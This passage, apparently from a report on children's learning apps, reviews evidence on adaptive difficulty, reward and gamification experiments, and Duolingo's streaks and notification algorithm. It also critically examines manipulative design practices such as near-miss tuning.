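A success rate also doesn't show why a problem is hard. Psychologists call a difficulty desirable if it slows a learner down during practice but helps the knowledge last. Spacing practice over days is the standard example, because a child who last did long division a week ago has to work to recall it. Tiny print and confusing instructions also lower the success rate, but without teaching anything. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork wrote about desirable difficulties in their 2011 chapter "Making things hard on yourself, but in a good way".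 *More confusion and frustration, better learning* reports a study of learning from examples that contain mistakes.

This creates a problem for a system that sets difficulty only by success rate. Suppose it brings back long division after a week and the child gets several problems wrong. The basic Elo rule lowers her ability rating and gives her easier work, although the effort of recalling the method may have been what she needed. To find out whether the struggle helped, a company would have to test her again later.

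Few trials isolate the effect of adaptive difficulty, and their results are mixed. Chung and colleagues, whose Taipei trial found a gain for teenagers learning Python, point out that many earlier studies compared adaptive practice with problems in random order, or measured time and completion instead of learning. Others combined the software with extra support such as teacher training, so it is hard to tell what the adaptation contributed. Of the two large field trials they consider closest to their own, one tested the British platform Eedi as a whole rather than its choice of problems, and the other, of Doodle Learning in Belize, found no significant improvement in maths scores. The Taipei result shows that a good algorithm can beat a sensible fixed order, but not that most algorithms do.

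### When easier problems win

A toy example with invented numbers shows the conflict between use and learning. A child has one evening to practise, and the software can offer her one of two sets of problems.

| Toy example | Problems she completes | Learning gain per problem | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder set | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Easier set | 30 | 0.6 | 18 |

A pupil might complete 30 problems from an easier set or 20 from a harder one, but learn more from the harder set. A system designed to maximise the number of problems completed would still choose the easier set. It would do the same if it were designed to maximise minutes of use and the easier set kept the pupil at the screen longer.

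Small changes to the numbers reverse the answer. If frustration made her stop after 17 of the harder problems, she would gain 17, and the easier set would be better for her as well. That is roughly what Jansen and colleagues seem to have found. Measuring learning could show which situation applied, but a system that measured only use would pick the easier set in both.

There is evidence of this conflict in real products. Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, varied the difficulty of an online maths game to test the common belief that players prefer a moderate challenge. In almost all cases, people played longer when the game was easier, but the versions they played longest produced the slowest learning. In the Math Garden experiment, by contrast, easier practice led to more learning. The two studies used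 different tasks and ranges of difficulty, and in Math Garden the extra problems may have more than made up for a smaller gain from each. A designer can't assume that either result will apply to a new product.

Designers can make problems attractive without making them easier. *Is difficulty overrated?* used more than 20,000 play sessions of an educational game to examine whether choice, novelty and suspense account for the appeal that designers usually credit to difficulty. If they do, a company could add them to hard problems instead of making the problems easier.

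A child who is stuck in Math Garden can click a question mark to see the answer, giving up only the coins she would have earned. Some children were skipping every problem that needed effort, possibly because they were keen to collect coins (the next section covers the effects of rewards). Savi, Ruijs and colleagues made the question mark unavailable for the first three, six or nine seconds of each problem for randomly chosen groups. Children skipped less and probably tried harder, and they did not spend less time on the task. It remained unclear whether they learned more, but this small obstacle pushed them towards effort when an easier way to skip would have pleased them more.

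### Tuning difficulty against the child

A system that can predict how often a child will succeed could also use that prediction to make her fail at a convenient moment. One way would be near-miss tuning, an idea from gambling. A slot machine that stops one symbol short of the jackpot can make a player want another go, even though the player has lost. Suppose a maths game requires eight correct answers out of ten to clear a level. At a success rate of 75%, a child has about a 53% chance of passing. If the software quietly lowers the rate to 65%, her chance falls to about 26% and her most likely score becomes seven, so she often misses by one and tries again.

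The software could also raise the difficulty to sell help. It would give the child problems well above her level, wait for a run of errors, and then offer to sell her a hint, an extra life or a way to skip ahead. For a child with an ability of 0, replacing problems rated −1.10 with problems rated +0.41 would lower her success rate from 75% to 40%. Johansson and colleagues used records of children's practice to estimate how each child reacts to repeated errors, and a seller could use the same records to predict when a child was about to give up.

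Either practice would count as manipulation on most of the philosophers' accounts. The child can't see that the target has moved, and she would expect harder problems anyway if she were improving. In Noggle's terms, the near miss makes her falsely believe that she is about to succeed, and the staged failure makes her falsely believe that she needs to buy help. Ordinary adaptive difficulty is just as hard for her to see, but it doesn't depend on her misunderstanding anything.

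The published accounts of Math Garden and the Khan Academy trial do not document either practice, but the researchers were not looking for them, and their findings are of little use in judging commercial maths games with secret algorithms. It is therefore unclear whether any learning product does either. An auditor with access to a company's logs could settle the question for that company by comparing children's success rate on the ten problems before each sales offer with their usual rate, and by checking whether levels that children narrowly fail are harder than the software's stated target. Vermeiren and colleagues argue that educational technology companies should publish their algorithms, which would at least give the auditor a stated target to check against.

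### Pupils who hardly practise

The best argument for engagement design is that practice can't help pupils who don't do it. In studies of learning software, Oreopoulos and Low write, the largest effects often come from a small minority of pupils who choose to use a product heavily. The education writer Laurence Holt named this the "5 percent problem" in 2024. Those pupils may be unusually motivated, so their results are weak evidence of how the software would affect everyone else. The median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year. In one study of an AI tutoring program, pupils were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report.

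On these figures, a company that refused on principle to use reminders, rewards or easier problems might leave most of its pupils with no benefit. A designer could fairly reply to critics that a slightly less efficient lesson is better than one the child never opens.

In the Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and Low, schools dealt with low use directly by having pupils use the software in existing remedial sessions. In 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, pupils who were behind in maths already attended these small-group sessions daily for 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend the sessions on Khan Academy with the Khanmigo tutor. The software used each pupil's latest test scores to set a starting level in four areas of maths. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other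 maths software.

Pupils in the chosen grades practised for an average of about 30 minutes a week over the two years, counting those who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Those still attending in the second year practised for about 45 minutes a week. Across both years, being in a chosen grade raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, though this estimate was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was close to zero in the first year and about 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more, but the difference between the years could be due to chance.

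In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, a post on the organisation's blog, Khan prefers a larger figure from the same paper, 0.14, which is the estimated effect on a pupil who took part for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low obtained it by scaling up the measured effect to allow for pupils who had left the sessions, and it would be too high if those pupils kept benefiting after they left. The 0.08 is the more direct result of the random assignment. That is still useful for a program that costs about $15 per pupil a year, but it is small beside the 0.2 to 0.4 that intensive human tutoring achieves for several thousand dollars.

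The AI tutor probably contributed little, since the gain per hour of practice was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without the tutor. Only 14.5% of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while 39.4% were bare answers to the tutor's questions.

The Tennessee evidence therefore supports the premise of the low-usage argument, but gives much less support to the usual remedy. Pupils practised because the school set aside the time and an adult was in the room. The main limit on their practice time was also outside the software's control. Cancelled sessions, testing, competing activities and absences took up much of the more than two hours timetabled each week, and a better reminder can't restore a cancelled session. A trial in 83 Indian boarding schools, all of which had Khan Academy, also suggests that school support matters. *How In-School Supervised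 Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) tested the effect of adding supervision and structure, and reported "massive learning gains".

One design change in Tennessee did target engagement. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically shortly after a page loaded, so pupils no longer had to click on it. The share of exercise sessions in which pupils wrote to the tutor did not detectably change. Reminders and rewards may matter more at home, where schools can't supervise children, but that needs separate evidence.

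More use doesn't always raise achievement, either. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial of a reading platform in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged pupils to use the software. Pupils used it more, but their achievement did not improve. Among the Tennessee pupils on Khan Academy, each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a test score about 0.015 standard deviations higher, while extra minutes made no difference once the analysis accounted for mastered skills. Pupils who master more skills may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that mastery caused the higher scores. It does suggest that a company that wants a quick measure of progress would do better to count skills than minutes.

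## Paying children in stickers and points: the reward experiments

Math Garden gives children coins, and other learning apps give them stickers, gems or badges. Designers add these rewards to get children to practise more. But a child who has been rewarded for an activity may be less keen on it once the rewards stop, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often this happens. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known experiment on the question, which involved nursery-school children, in 1973.

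### The Good Player award

The experiment took place at a nursery school on Stanford University's campus, with children aged about three to five. The researchers put out felt-tip pens and paper during free play and recorded how long each child drew. They chose children who already liked drawing, and 51 completed the study. An experimenter later took each child to another room to draw for about six minutes.

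The researchers randomly assigned the children to three groups. The first group saw a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon, and agreed to draw in order to win one. The second drew without being promised a reward and received the same certificate afterwards as a surprise. The third neither expected nor received anything.

One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play, and nobody offered an award. Observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much of the free play each child spent drawing.

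| Group | Children | Share of free-play time spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Promised the award | 18 | 8.6% |
| Surprised with the award | 18 | 18.1% |
| No award | 15 | 16.7% |

Children who had drawn for a promised award now drew about half as much as the others. The certificate itself can't have caused the difference, because the children who got it as a surprise drew as much as those who got nothing. The promise also seems to have affected the quality of the drawings. Judges who did not know which group each child was in rated the pictures on a five-point scale, and the averages were 2.2 for the promised group, 2.9 for the surprised group and 2.7 for the group without an award.

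Lepper and his colleagues called their explanation overjustification. People partly work out why they do things by looking at the circumstances. A girl who draws without expecting a prize can conclude that she likes drawing. If she draws for a certificate, she has a second sufficient reason, and she may decide that the certificate was why she drew. She would then have less reason to draw when nobody offers one.

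Critics of this explanation pointed out that nursery-age children show the effect even though they are poor at discounting one cause when they notice another. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan offer a rival explanation that requires less reasoning from the child. They argue that a reward reduces a person's interest when it feels like an attempt to control her, and can increase it when she takes the reward as a sign that she is doing well.

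The groups were small, and the children did one activity they already enjoyed, once, for one award. A learning app, by contrast, may give hundreds of rewards for work a child would never have chosen.

### The dispute over the evidence

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards generally do not reduce intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Two years later, Eisenberger and Cameron argued in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* that the harm occurs only under "highly restricted, easily avoidable conditions".

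In *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 studies and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main measure, also used at the nursery school, was how much people do an activity when they are free to choose and no reward is offered. The table shows the difference between rewarded and unrewarded people, in standard deviations, for each type of reward, along with the reward's likely counterpart in a learning app.

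| Reward | Possible counterpart in an app | Effect on later free-choice activity |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | "You found a quicker method" | +0.33 |
| Tangible reward, unexpected | A surprise sticker | +0.01 |
| Promised reward for taking part | Gems for opening a lesson | −0.40 |
| Promised reward for finishing | A badge for completing a unit | −0.36 |
| Promised reward for doing well | A prize for nine out of ten | −0.28 |

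If the scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of −0.40 means that the average unrewarded person later did more of the activity than about 66% of the rewarded people. Rewards had a smaller effect on how interested people said they were, −0.15 when the reward was for taking part and −0.17 when it was for finishing.

The results were worse for children than for university students. A promised reward for taking part lowered children's later activity by 0.43 and students' by 0.21. Praise raised students' activity by 0.43, but the gain for children was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. The largest drop, 0.88, came when rewards depended on performance and people received less than the maximum. Only six experiments tested this, but many apps do something similar when they award one star out of three.

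The two sides disagreed partly about which tasks to count. Deci and his colleagues objected that the 1994 analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones. People have no interest in a dull task for a reward to reduce, so including dull tasks can hide the harm rewards do on interesting ones. Cameron's group then analyzed the two kinds separately and found that rewards made people more likely to choose dull tasks later. On interesting tasks, praise helped, but tangible rewards did harm if people expected them and they were only loosely tied to performance. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that the new analysis appeared to repeat earlier errors.

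Both sides of this exchange agree that promising a tangible reward merely for taking part in something a person already enjoys tends to reduce later interest in it. This is the case closest to the nursery-school experiment. Neither side finds much harm from surprise rewards or from rewards for tasks that were already boring. They still disagree about the effects of promising rewards for doing well, and about how common the conditions in which rewards do harm are in schools.

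Whether a sticker is a good idea can therefore depend on how much the child already enjoys the activity. A boy who finds times tables tedious has little interest to lose, and the sticker may get him through enough practice to become competent. A girl who already reads for pleasure is at more risk of losing interest if an app starts rewarding her for each story. Adaptive software could in principle tell them apart and reward only the child who doesn't come back unprompted.

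An ordinary A/B test is unlikely to reveal the harm, because it compares groups while the rewards are still running. The harm appears after the rewards stop, or outside the app, when a child leaves a library book unopened because reading it earns no reward. A company could look for it by withdrawing rewards from a random group of children after a term, then comparing how much they read with how much children who never had rewards read.

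The experiments are an imperfect guide to apps. Most used a single session, although researchers have also found the effect after a classroom token scheme that rewarded children repeatedly. It is also unclear whether a point on a screen counts as a tangible reward. It has no use outside the app, and it may also show the child her progress, which would make it more like praise.

Larger payments don't necessarily produce more learning, either. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, tested money and school trips as incentives for pupils preparing for GCSEs, the national exams taken at about 16. The foundation's *Cash for grades?* reports that pupils' approach to classwork improved somewhat, but neither incentive had a significant overall effect on results in English, maths or science. An app would record that sort of extra effort in class as engagement.

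### Fixed and variable schedules

The timing of rewards affects behaviour too. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues studied this in rats and pigeons that pressed levers or pecked discs for food. A reward schedule is the rule for when an action earns a reward. It can depend on the number of actions (a ratio schedule) or on the time since the last reward (an interval schedule), and either can be fixed or variable.

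| Schedule | Example in a learning app | Typical behaviour of animals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A sticker after every fifth lesson | Rapid work, then a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | A sticker after five lessons on average | Rapid, steady work with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | A chest that refills every 24 hours | Little work at first, more as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | A gift that appears at unpredictable times | Slow, steady work |

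The ratio schedules differ in whether they give a child a natural time to stop. Suppose a girl gets a sticker after every fifth lesson. Just after she gets one, she is five lessons from the next, so it is a natural time to stop. Now suppose that each lesson has a one-in-five chance of earning her a sticker. She still gets one for every five lessons on average, but the next lesson is always equally likely to earn her one, so no time is better for stopping than any other.

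The variable schedule also makes it harder to notice that the rewards have ended. On the fixed schedule, she can tell that something has changed when the fifth lesson brings no sticker. On the variable one, she would go ten lessons without a sticker about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power) even if the rewards were continuing, so a long gap is only weak evidence that they have stopped. Animals trained on variable schedules likewise keep responding longer after the food stops.

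Critics often compare apps to slot machines because slot machines pay out on a variable ratio schedule. The European Commission also gives addictive reinforcement schedules as an example in its guidance on manipulative AI, which a later section covers.

The comparison has some biological support. *Toward a Science of Learning Games* (Howard-Jones, Demetriou and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz measured the activity of monkeys' brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. When a signal meant that a reward was certain, the cells responded briefly to the signal and hardly at all to the reward. When the signal meant a 50% chance of reward, the cells responded to it and then became increasingly active until the moment the reward might arrive, so uncertainty produced more dopamine activity overall.

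People also seem to repeat an action more often for an uncertain reward than for a certain one. Shen, Hsee and Talloen (2018) found this in four experiments with real consequences for the participants, even when the certain reward was worth more money. The effect occurred only when people learned the outcome immediately. It also appeared only after they had begun repeating the action, which suggests that people would not foresee it when deciding whether to start. A company could use this effect to get more activity from users while giving them less.

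A maths app is still very different from a slot machine. Skinner's animals were usually hungry and had little else to do in their cages, while a child at home can eat or find another activity. Gamblers risk their own money and may keep playing to win it back. Coins that can't be bought or sold give a child no money to win back, though an app that sells chances at a random prize is much closer to gambling. Few parents worry about snakes and ladders, even though it depends entirely on the roll of a die.

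Animal experiments also reveal little about whether a child learns any maths. Howard-Jones and colleagues point out that "learning" in this field means a change in how much reward one expects from an action. A pigeon that has learned to peck a disc has learned where food comes from, and a child on the same kind of schedule might learn only that tapping quickly produces coins.

### When uncertain rewards help learning

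Howard-Jones, an education researcher at the University of Bristol, has spent years testing whether teachers can use uncertainty to make schoolwork more attractive. In one study, a class of pupils aged about 11 judged whether 30 mathematical statements were true or false. Before each one, they chose whether Mr Certain or Mr Uncertain would ask it. For a correct answer, Mr Certain gave one point, while Mr Uncertain tossed an animated coin and gave either two points or none. The average reward was the same, but the pupils preferred Mr Uncertain, and their preference grew as the game went on.

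In another study, pairs of 13- and 14-year-olds played a science game that combined questions with chance. They blamed failures on bad luck but took successes as proof of ability, often celebrating with singing and dancing. Large losses upset them, but they didn't give up. In *Surprise surprise*, Howard-Jones adds that pupils rarely complained that pure chance was unfair, even when it changed their scores drastically. They did complain about things that might reflect on ability, such as someone else getting an easier question.

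This gives designers a reason to use chance that has nothing to do with compulsion. According to research that Howard-Jones and colleagues cite, students seek harder problems when a task is presented as a game, and are most comfortable with schoolwork when they feel about 88% sure of succeeding. A coin toss adds suspense without making the sums harder, and lets a child who does badly protect her pride by blaming luck.

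Howard-Jones and colleagues also tested recall, since people can enjoy a game without learning from it. Sixteen postgraduates chose one of four boxes containing varying numbers of points, and kept the points only if they then answered a quiz question correctly. The researchers used a mathematical model to estimate how many points each person expected to find in the box. The gap between the actual and expected reward, called the prediction error, helped predict whether the person would recall the answer. This links pleasant surprises to memory, but it doesn't show that people learn more from random rewards than from fixed ones, because everyone played with varying rewards.

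A later experiment by Howard-Jones, Jay and colleagues (2016), *Gamification of Learning Deactivates the Default Mode Network*, did include a comparison. In a brain scanner, 24 adults studied short texts in three ways. In one, they read an example question with its answer. In another, they answered the question themselves for a fixed ten points. In the third, they competed with a partner for points that rose from 1 to 19 over the session, and could gamble their winnings, double or nothing, on a wheel of fortune. They took tests before the session, just after it, and three to four weeks later.

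| Way of studying | Score before (out of 10) | Score just after | Score 3–4 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 3.92 | 5.50 | 3.63 |
| Quiz with fixed points | 3.42 | 5.58 | 4.17 |
| Competition, rising points and wheel | 3.21 | 6.25 | 4.38 |

Across the two later tests, participants gained significantly more from the game than from the other two methods combined, although the differences among the three methods were not significant at either test alone. They also found the game the most engaging and the most stressful. Part of the game's advantage comes from a lower starting score, which accounts for nearly half of its extra 1.46-point gain over reading only on the immediate test. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the wheel from the effects of the competition or the rising points, so it is weak evidence for an effect of uncertainty in particular.

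Ozcelik, Cagiltay and Ozcelik (2013), in *The effect of uncertainty on learning in game-like environments*, isolated uncertainty better by comparing versions of one tool with and without it. Participants learned more from the version with uncertainty. More motivated participants tended to spend longer on the questions and answer more accurately, so the benefit may have come from extra time and care.

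The most relevant positive result for primary schools comes from Devonshire, Davis and colleagues, in *Risk-based learning games improve long-term retention of information among school pupils*. Undergraduates gave 90-minute neuroscience workshops to 448 pupils aged 9 and 10. Pupils who played a learning game that involved risk found the workshop more interesting than the other groups did and remembered more of it a week later. One lively session with visitors may not predict how well the same game would work in every lesson.

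The largest classroom test, the Education Endowment Foundation's *Sci-napse* trial, had disappointing results. It was based on the Bristol research and involved 4,976 pupils in 197 English secondary schools. Science teachers were to use an online tool to put quiz questions into their lessons. In some classes, a correct answer earned fixed points. In others, the points rose during the lesson and pupils could gamble them on a wheel of fortune. Control classes carried on as usual.

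Pupils in both kinds of quiz class made about one month less progress in science than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial found no difference between fixed points and the wheel's uncertain rewards. But only 54% of teachers with fixed points and 29% of those with the wheel met the minimum requirements for using the programme. Teachers struggled with the software and with fitting six questions into a lesson.

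Among classes that met the requirements, those with fixed points made about three months' extra progress, and those with the wheel made a small gain. Kay, in *Evidence in the absence of impact*, a post on the charity's blog, warns that teachers who carry out a programme properly may be better teachers in other ways, so the programme may not have caused the extra progress. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well a wheel of fortune works when teachers use it, but it shows that a promising laboratory result can disappear in ordinary lessons.

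Even so, the studies give good reason to reject unpredictability alone as a test of manipulation. The pupils who chose Mr Uncertain knew the odds and saw the result at once. They could switch to Mr Certain on any question, and the game ended after 30 questions. An app might hide the odds of its mystery box, adjust them to whatever brings each child back, and keep the box closed until the next day. That design also uses chance, but the child can't see how it works and has to return to find out what she has won.

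### Points, badges and leaderboards in lessons

Most learning products use several rewards together. Researchers call this gamification, the use of game elements such as points, badges, leaderboards and storylines in an activity that is not a game. *The Gamification of Learning* (Sailer and Homner, 2020) combined the experiments available at the time. Compared with lessons without these elements, gamified lessons improved knowledge and understanding by 0.49 standard deviations, motivation by 0.36 and behaviour, such as skilled performance, by 0.25. The gain in knowledge held up in the more rigorous studies, but the gains in motivation and behaviour were less stable. This pattern fits poorly with the usual theory that points help students learn by motivating them.

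Results vary widely across later reviews. Li, Ma and Shi (2023) combined 41 studies with more than 5,000 participants and found an average effect on learning outcomes of 0.82. The true effect may be smaller, because short trials, tests written by the researchers and journals' tendency to publish successes can inflate the average. Li, Hew and Du (2024) looked at motivation in 35 comparisons and found a gain of only 0.26 in intrinsic motivation. Students felt more independent and much more connected to others, but hardly more competent.

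These averages are compatible with the nursery-school experiment. Most gamification studies measure motivation while the points are still available, whereas Lepper and his colleagues measured it after the award was no longer offered. The reviews also mix very different designs. A leaderboard that ranks a class and a story about rescuing a dragon both count as gamification, so a designer can't tell from the average whether to use either.

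Novelty may account for some of the benefit. Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) followed 756 undergraduates through 14 weeks of a programming course with gamified exercises. The benefit began to shrink after about four weeks, so a two-week trial would have measured it near its peak. It partly recovered later, perhaps because students had become familiar with the system.

Hanus and Fox (2015) compared two sections of a university course over 16 weeks, one of which had badges and a leaderboard. Over time, students in that section became less motivated than those in the other, and their lower motivation was associated with lower final exam scores. The researchers did not assign students to sections at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even so, both sides of the older dispute would predict harm in this case, because the students received expected rewards for taking part in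 a subject they had chosen and that presumably interested some of them.

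## Streaks and reminders: Duolingo

Most students in those gamification studies had to finish their courses whether or not they liked the badges. Duolingo depends on people choosing to open its language app, usually alone and at home. Castro and Valença (2025), in *Teaching or Manipulating?*, put its active users at more than 100 million in 2024, including many children. The company often publishes the results of its experiments, so outsiders can see how several of its features affect use of the app.

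### The streak and the streak freeze

A Duolingo streak counts the consecutive days on which a learner has finished at least one lesson. Lessons are short, so the target is easy to meet even on a bad day. According to Deconstructor of Fun, a site that analyses game design, a new user picks a language, sets a daily goal, takes a placement lesson and commits to a streak of 7, 14 or 30 days before the app asks her to create an account.

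Duolingo explains that the streak motivates people differently as it grows. Going from two days to three is a 50% increase and feels like an achievement, but going from 200 to 201 is an increase of only 0.5%. By then the company relies on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It says openly that the longer the streak, the more likely people are to practise to protect it. Since losing a streak doesn't mean losing any knowledge, as Duolingo also acknowledges, a learner on day 201 is mostly protecting the number.

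The streak freeze softens the pressure by preserving the count through a missed day. Learners can hold two at a time. Duolingo introduced the second partly because research suggested that a little slack keeps people going better than rigid rules do, and more people then used the app each day. A freeze isn't always free, though. A company screenshot shows a learner with a three-day streak, no freezes left, and a button to refill them for 400 gems, the app's currency.

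The table shows what Duolingo has reported about these and related features. *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) collects two of the results, and Smashing Magazine's *Designing A Streak System* (2026) describes the red badge test.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| A livelier animation when the streak grows | New learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app a week later |
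| Highlighting the streak | Daily users up 1%, retention after 14 days up 3% |
| Allowing two streak freezes | Daily users up 0.38% |
| Offering a "streak wager", a bet on keeping the streak, after a lesson | Retention after 7 days up 14% |
| A red badge on the app's icon | Daily users up 6% |

These results are decent evidence that the features bring people back, but not that anybody learned more Spanish.

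Duolingo also reports that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to complete their course, but this is much weaker evidence of the streak's effect. People who practise for seven days running were probably keener to begin with and would finish more courses even without a streak counter. Critics also overlook this difference between learners. SmarterArticles' *Slot Machines in the Classroom* (2026) treats a similar comparison as plain evidence of the streak's power over users.

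### Leagues, hearts and boosts

Leagues are weekly leaderboards that rank learners by the points they earn, mostly against strangers. They rely on social comparison. They were still running in August 2026, when *Duolingo Users Are Drowning in Strangers' Activity Feeds* (Park, 2026) reported complaints about unknown rivals filling people's feeds. A learner can climb the leaderboard by learning more or by repeating easy lessons that earn many points.

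*When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) examined the misuse of Duolingo's game elements by analysing nine years of posts on its forums and interviewing 15 users. The most common reasons for misuse included competitiveness, getting carried away by the fun and copying other people. Users described harm to their learning and well-being, and some pressure to be dishonest. Because the researchers specifically looked for misuse, the study can't show how common it is.

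Duolingo's hearts, or lives, limit how many mistakes a learner can make. A learner on the free version who runs out has to pause or wait for more, while the paid plan, which Internet Matters lists from £4.99 a month, removes the limit. In 2025 Duolingo began replacing hearts with an energy meter that every exercise draws on, even when the answer is right. Both systems rely on scarcity and interrupt people who want to continue, whereas a streak pushes people to continue when they might rather stop. A child who runs out before finishing the day's lesson risks losing her streak and is offered a way to pay to keep going. Hearts also penalize mistakes, which is an odd incentive in a subject where learners need to attempt sentences they may get wrong.

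A newer Duolingo feature, the XP Boost, encourages learners to continue when they are about to stop. *I love Duolingo, but its XP Boosts are driving me mad* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes sitting down tired to do one five-minute lesson and save the streak. When the lesson ends, a chest opens and triples the points for the next ten minutes. The boost starts immediately, so anyone who stops wastes it. Siddiqui likes streaks and credits them with building a learning habit, but finds that the countdown has made the habit a source of anxiety. The end of a lesson is a natural place to stop, and the boost removes it, much as a variable reward schedule does.

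### How Duolingo chooses a reminder

Duolingo's reminders often come from its characters. Deconstructor of Fun reproduces one from Lily, a deadpan teenager: "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak. Just saying." In another, Oscar complains to his diary that his apprentice is ignoring him. The Decision Lab's *Streak Creep* quotes a blunter one, "You made Duo sad", which refers to the company's green owl mascot. According to Deconstructor of Fun, this approach appeals to designers because a notification from a familiar character feels like someone expecting you to turn up, rather than like marketing from a company. The bedtime reminder discussed earlier works the same way.

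Duolingo picks the message with a bandit algorithm, which Yancey and Settles, of Duolingo, published in 2020 in "A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications". A bandit is a program that chooses repeatedly from a set of options and learns which work best. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler with a bag of tokens would try many machines at first, then put more tokens into those that had paid out most. Duolingo describes its version in a post for general readers.

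1. Staff write message templates and test each on a small number of learners. The successful ones join the pool.

2. For each learner each day, the system sets aside templates that don't apply. A message about a streak wager makes sense only to someone who has made one, and some messages can go out only on Mondays. These are the "sleeping" options.

3. It scores each remaining template by how often learners complete a lesson after receiving it. The comparison is with similar learners who received a different template, because people with very long streaks will do a lesson whatever the message says.

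4. It lowers the score of any template the learner has seen recently. Duolingo had found that a message loses force with repetition and regains it with time, so the penalty fades along the same kind of forgetting curve that the company uses to model memory for words. This is the "recovering" part.

5. It favours the templates with the best adjusted scores, records what the learner does next, and updates the scores.

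A hypothetical example shows why the third and fourth steps matter. Suppose message A is written for learners with long streaks, and 60% of those who get it complete a lesson, compared with 59% of similar learners who get a different message. Message B goes to learners who have drifted away, and 11% of them complete a lesson, compared with 10% of similar learners who get a different message. A has a much higher completion rate, but B gets the higher score because it raises completion by 10% in relative terms, while A raises it by about 2%.

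Suppose a learner who could receive either message got B today and hasn't seen A recently. If the penalty for a message just sent is 12 points and halves every week, B's score drops from 10 to −2, below A's score of 2. After a week the penalty has shrunk to 6 and B's score is back up to 4, ahead of A's.

The company developed the scoring from about 200 million reminders sent over five weeks. It found, for instance, that a message reading "Time for" and the language's name worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English. In the live test, the bandit produced the 0.5% gain in daily users reported earlier. Better selection added this gain to reminders that already worked, because, as Boykis (2022) points out in *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, the comparison group received messages chosen at random from a pool that years of testing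 had already refined.

The reward in this system is a completed lesson. The data Duolingo released with the paper record whether each person "converted" within two hours of the notification. A lesson that a child completes in bed while half paying attention counts as much as one she does with full attention after school. The system also has no separate penalty for making people feel bad, so a template that induces guilt can keep a high score as long as people respond to it.

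The sad owl matters for the argument about intention because employees, not the algorithm, invented it. They write the templates, choose the algorithm's reward and decide which templates enter the pool. Duolingo wrote in its own post that most readers have probably felt a bit guilty when swiping a reminder away. This is fairly good evidence of the carelessness in Klenk's definition, at least when the recipient is a child. It is weaker evidence that anything is hidden, since Duolingo has published the method and the data, although a nine-year-old will not have read them.

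### Which features reach children

Duolingo asks anyone who gives an age under 13 for a parent's email address and sets up a child account. According to a July 2026 summary of the privacy policy by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, these accounts have no personalised advertising or third-party behavioural tracking, and their social features are restricted. Sources disagree about the extent of the social restrictions. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, writes that child accounts have no leaderboards and can't add friends, while ExpressVPN writes that children can still appear in leaderboards, follow other users and react to their achievements. The difference may reflect changes to the app or variation between countries, so parents concerned about leaderboards can best check on the child's own screen.

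The restrictions mostly concern privacy and contact with strangers. Turning off third-party tracking would not by itself stop Duolingo from using its own records of which reminders worked. The company also doesn't verify age, so a ten-year-old who enters an earlier birth year gets the full adult design.

Children know about these features. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, rates the app for ages 13 and up, but its *Parents' Guide to Duolingo* (Brereton) also summarises 44 reviews by children. Many praise the daily goals and the leagues, many dislike being sold premium features, and some joke about the owl's "evil" notifications. The jokes suggest that some children recognise the guilt-tripping and treat it as a game. Castro and Valença, who examined the interface with children's rights in mind, praised Duolingo's clear screens but classed the frequent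 notifications and emotionally charged images as manipulative. They assessed the design and did not measure how children respond to it.

### Goal drift and gamified obligation

In *The Evil Bird and the Right to Disconnect*, Kuo, Zhao and Scott (2026) held online interviews with pairs of parents and children in North America about the family's daily use of Duolingo. They were looking for exit dark patterns, their term for designs that make an app harder to leave. They presented the results at a conference on children and interaction design in June 2026.

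They describe two effects, goal drift and gamified obligation. In goal drift, a child who wanted to master a language ends up maintaining a streak. A girl might take up Spanish to talk to her grandmother and, six months later, spend each evening on the shortest lesson she already knows. Gamified obligation is the guilt or disappointment that comes with leaving the app.

Goal drift and obligation can occur separately. One child might cheerfully keep up a streak while learning nothing, and another might learn well but still feel awful about missing a day. Goal drift depends on what the app counts, so changing the count might fix it. Obligation depends on what happens when a child stops, so it would need a different remedy.

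Adults report much the same thing. In *Our Gamified Lives*, Cooperman (2026) remembers coming home tired and rushing through lessons to finish before midnight. It took her months to notice that the app was making her tense. She connects this with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple score gradually replaces a person's richer reasons for doing something.

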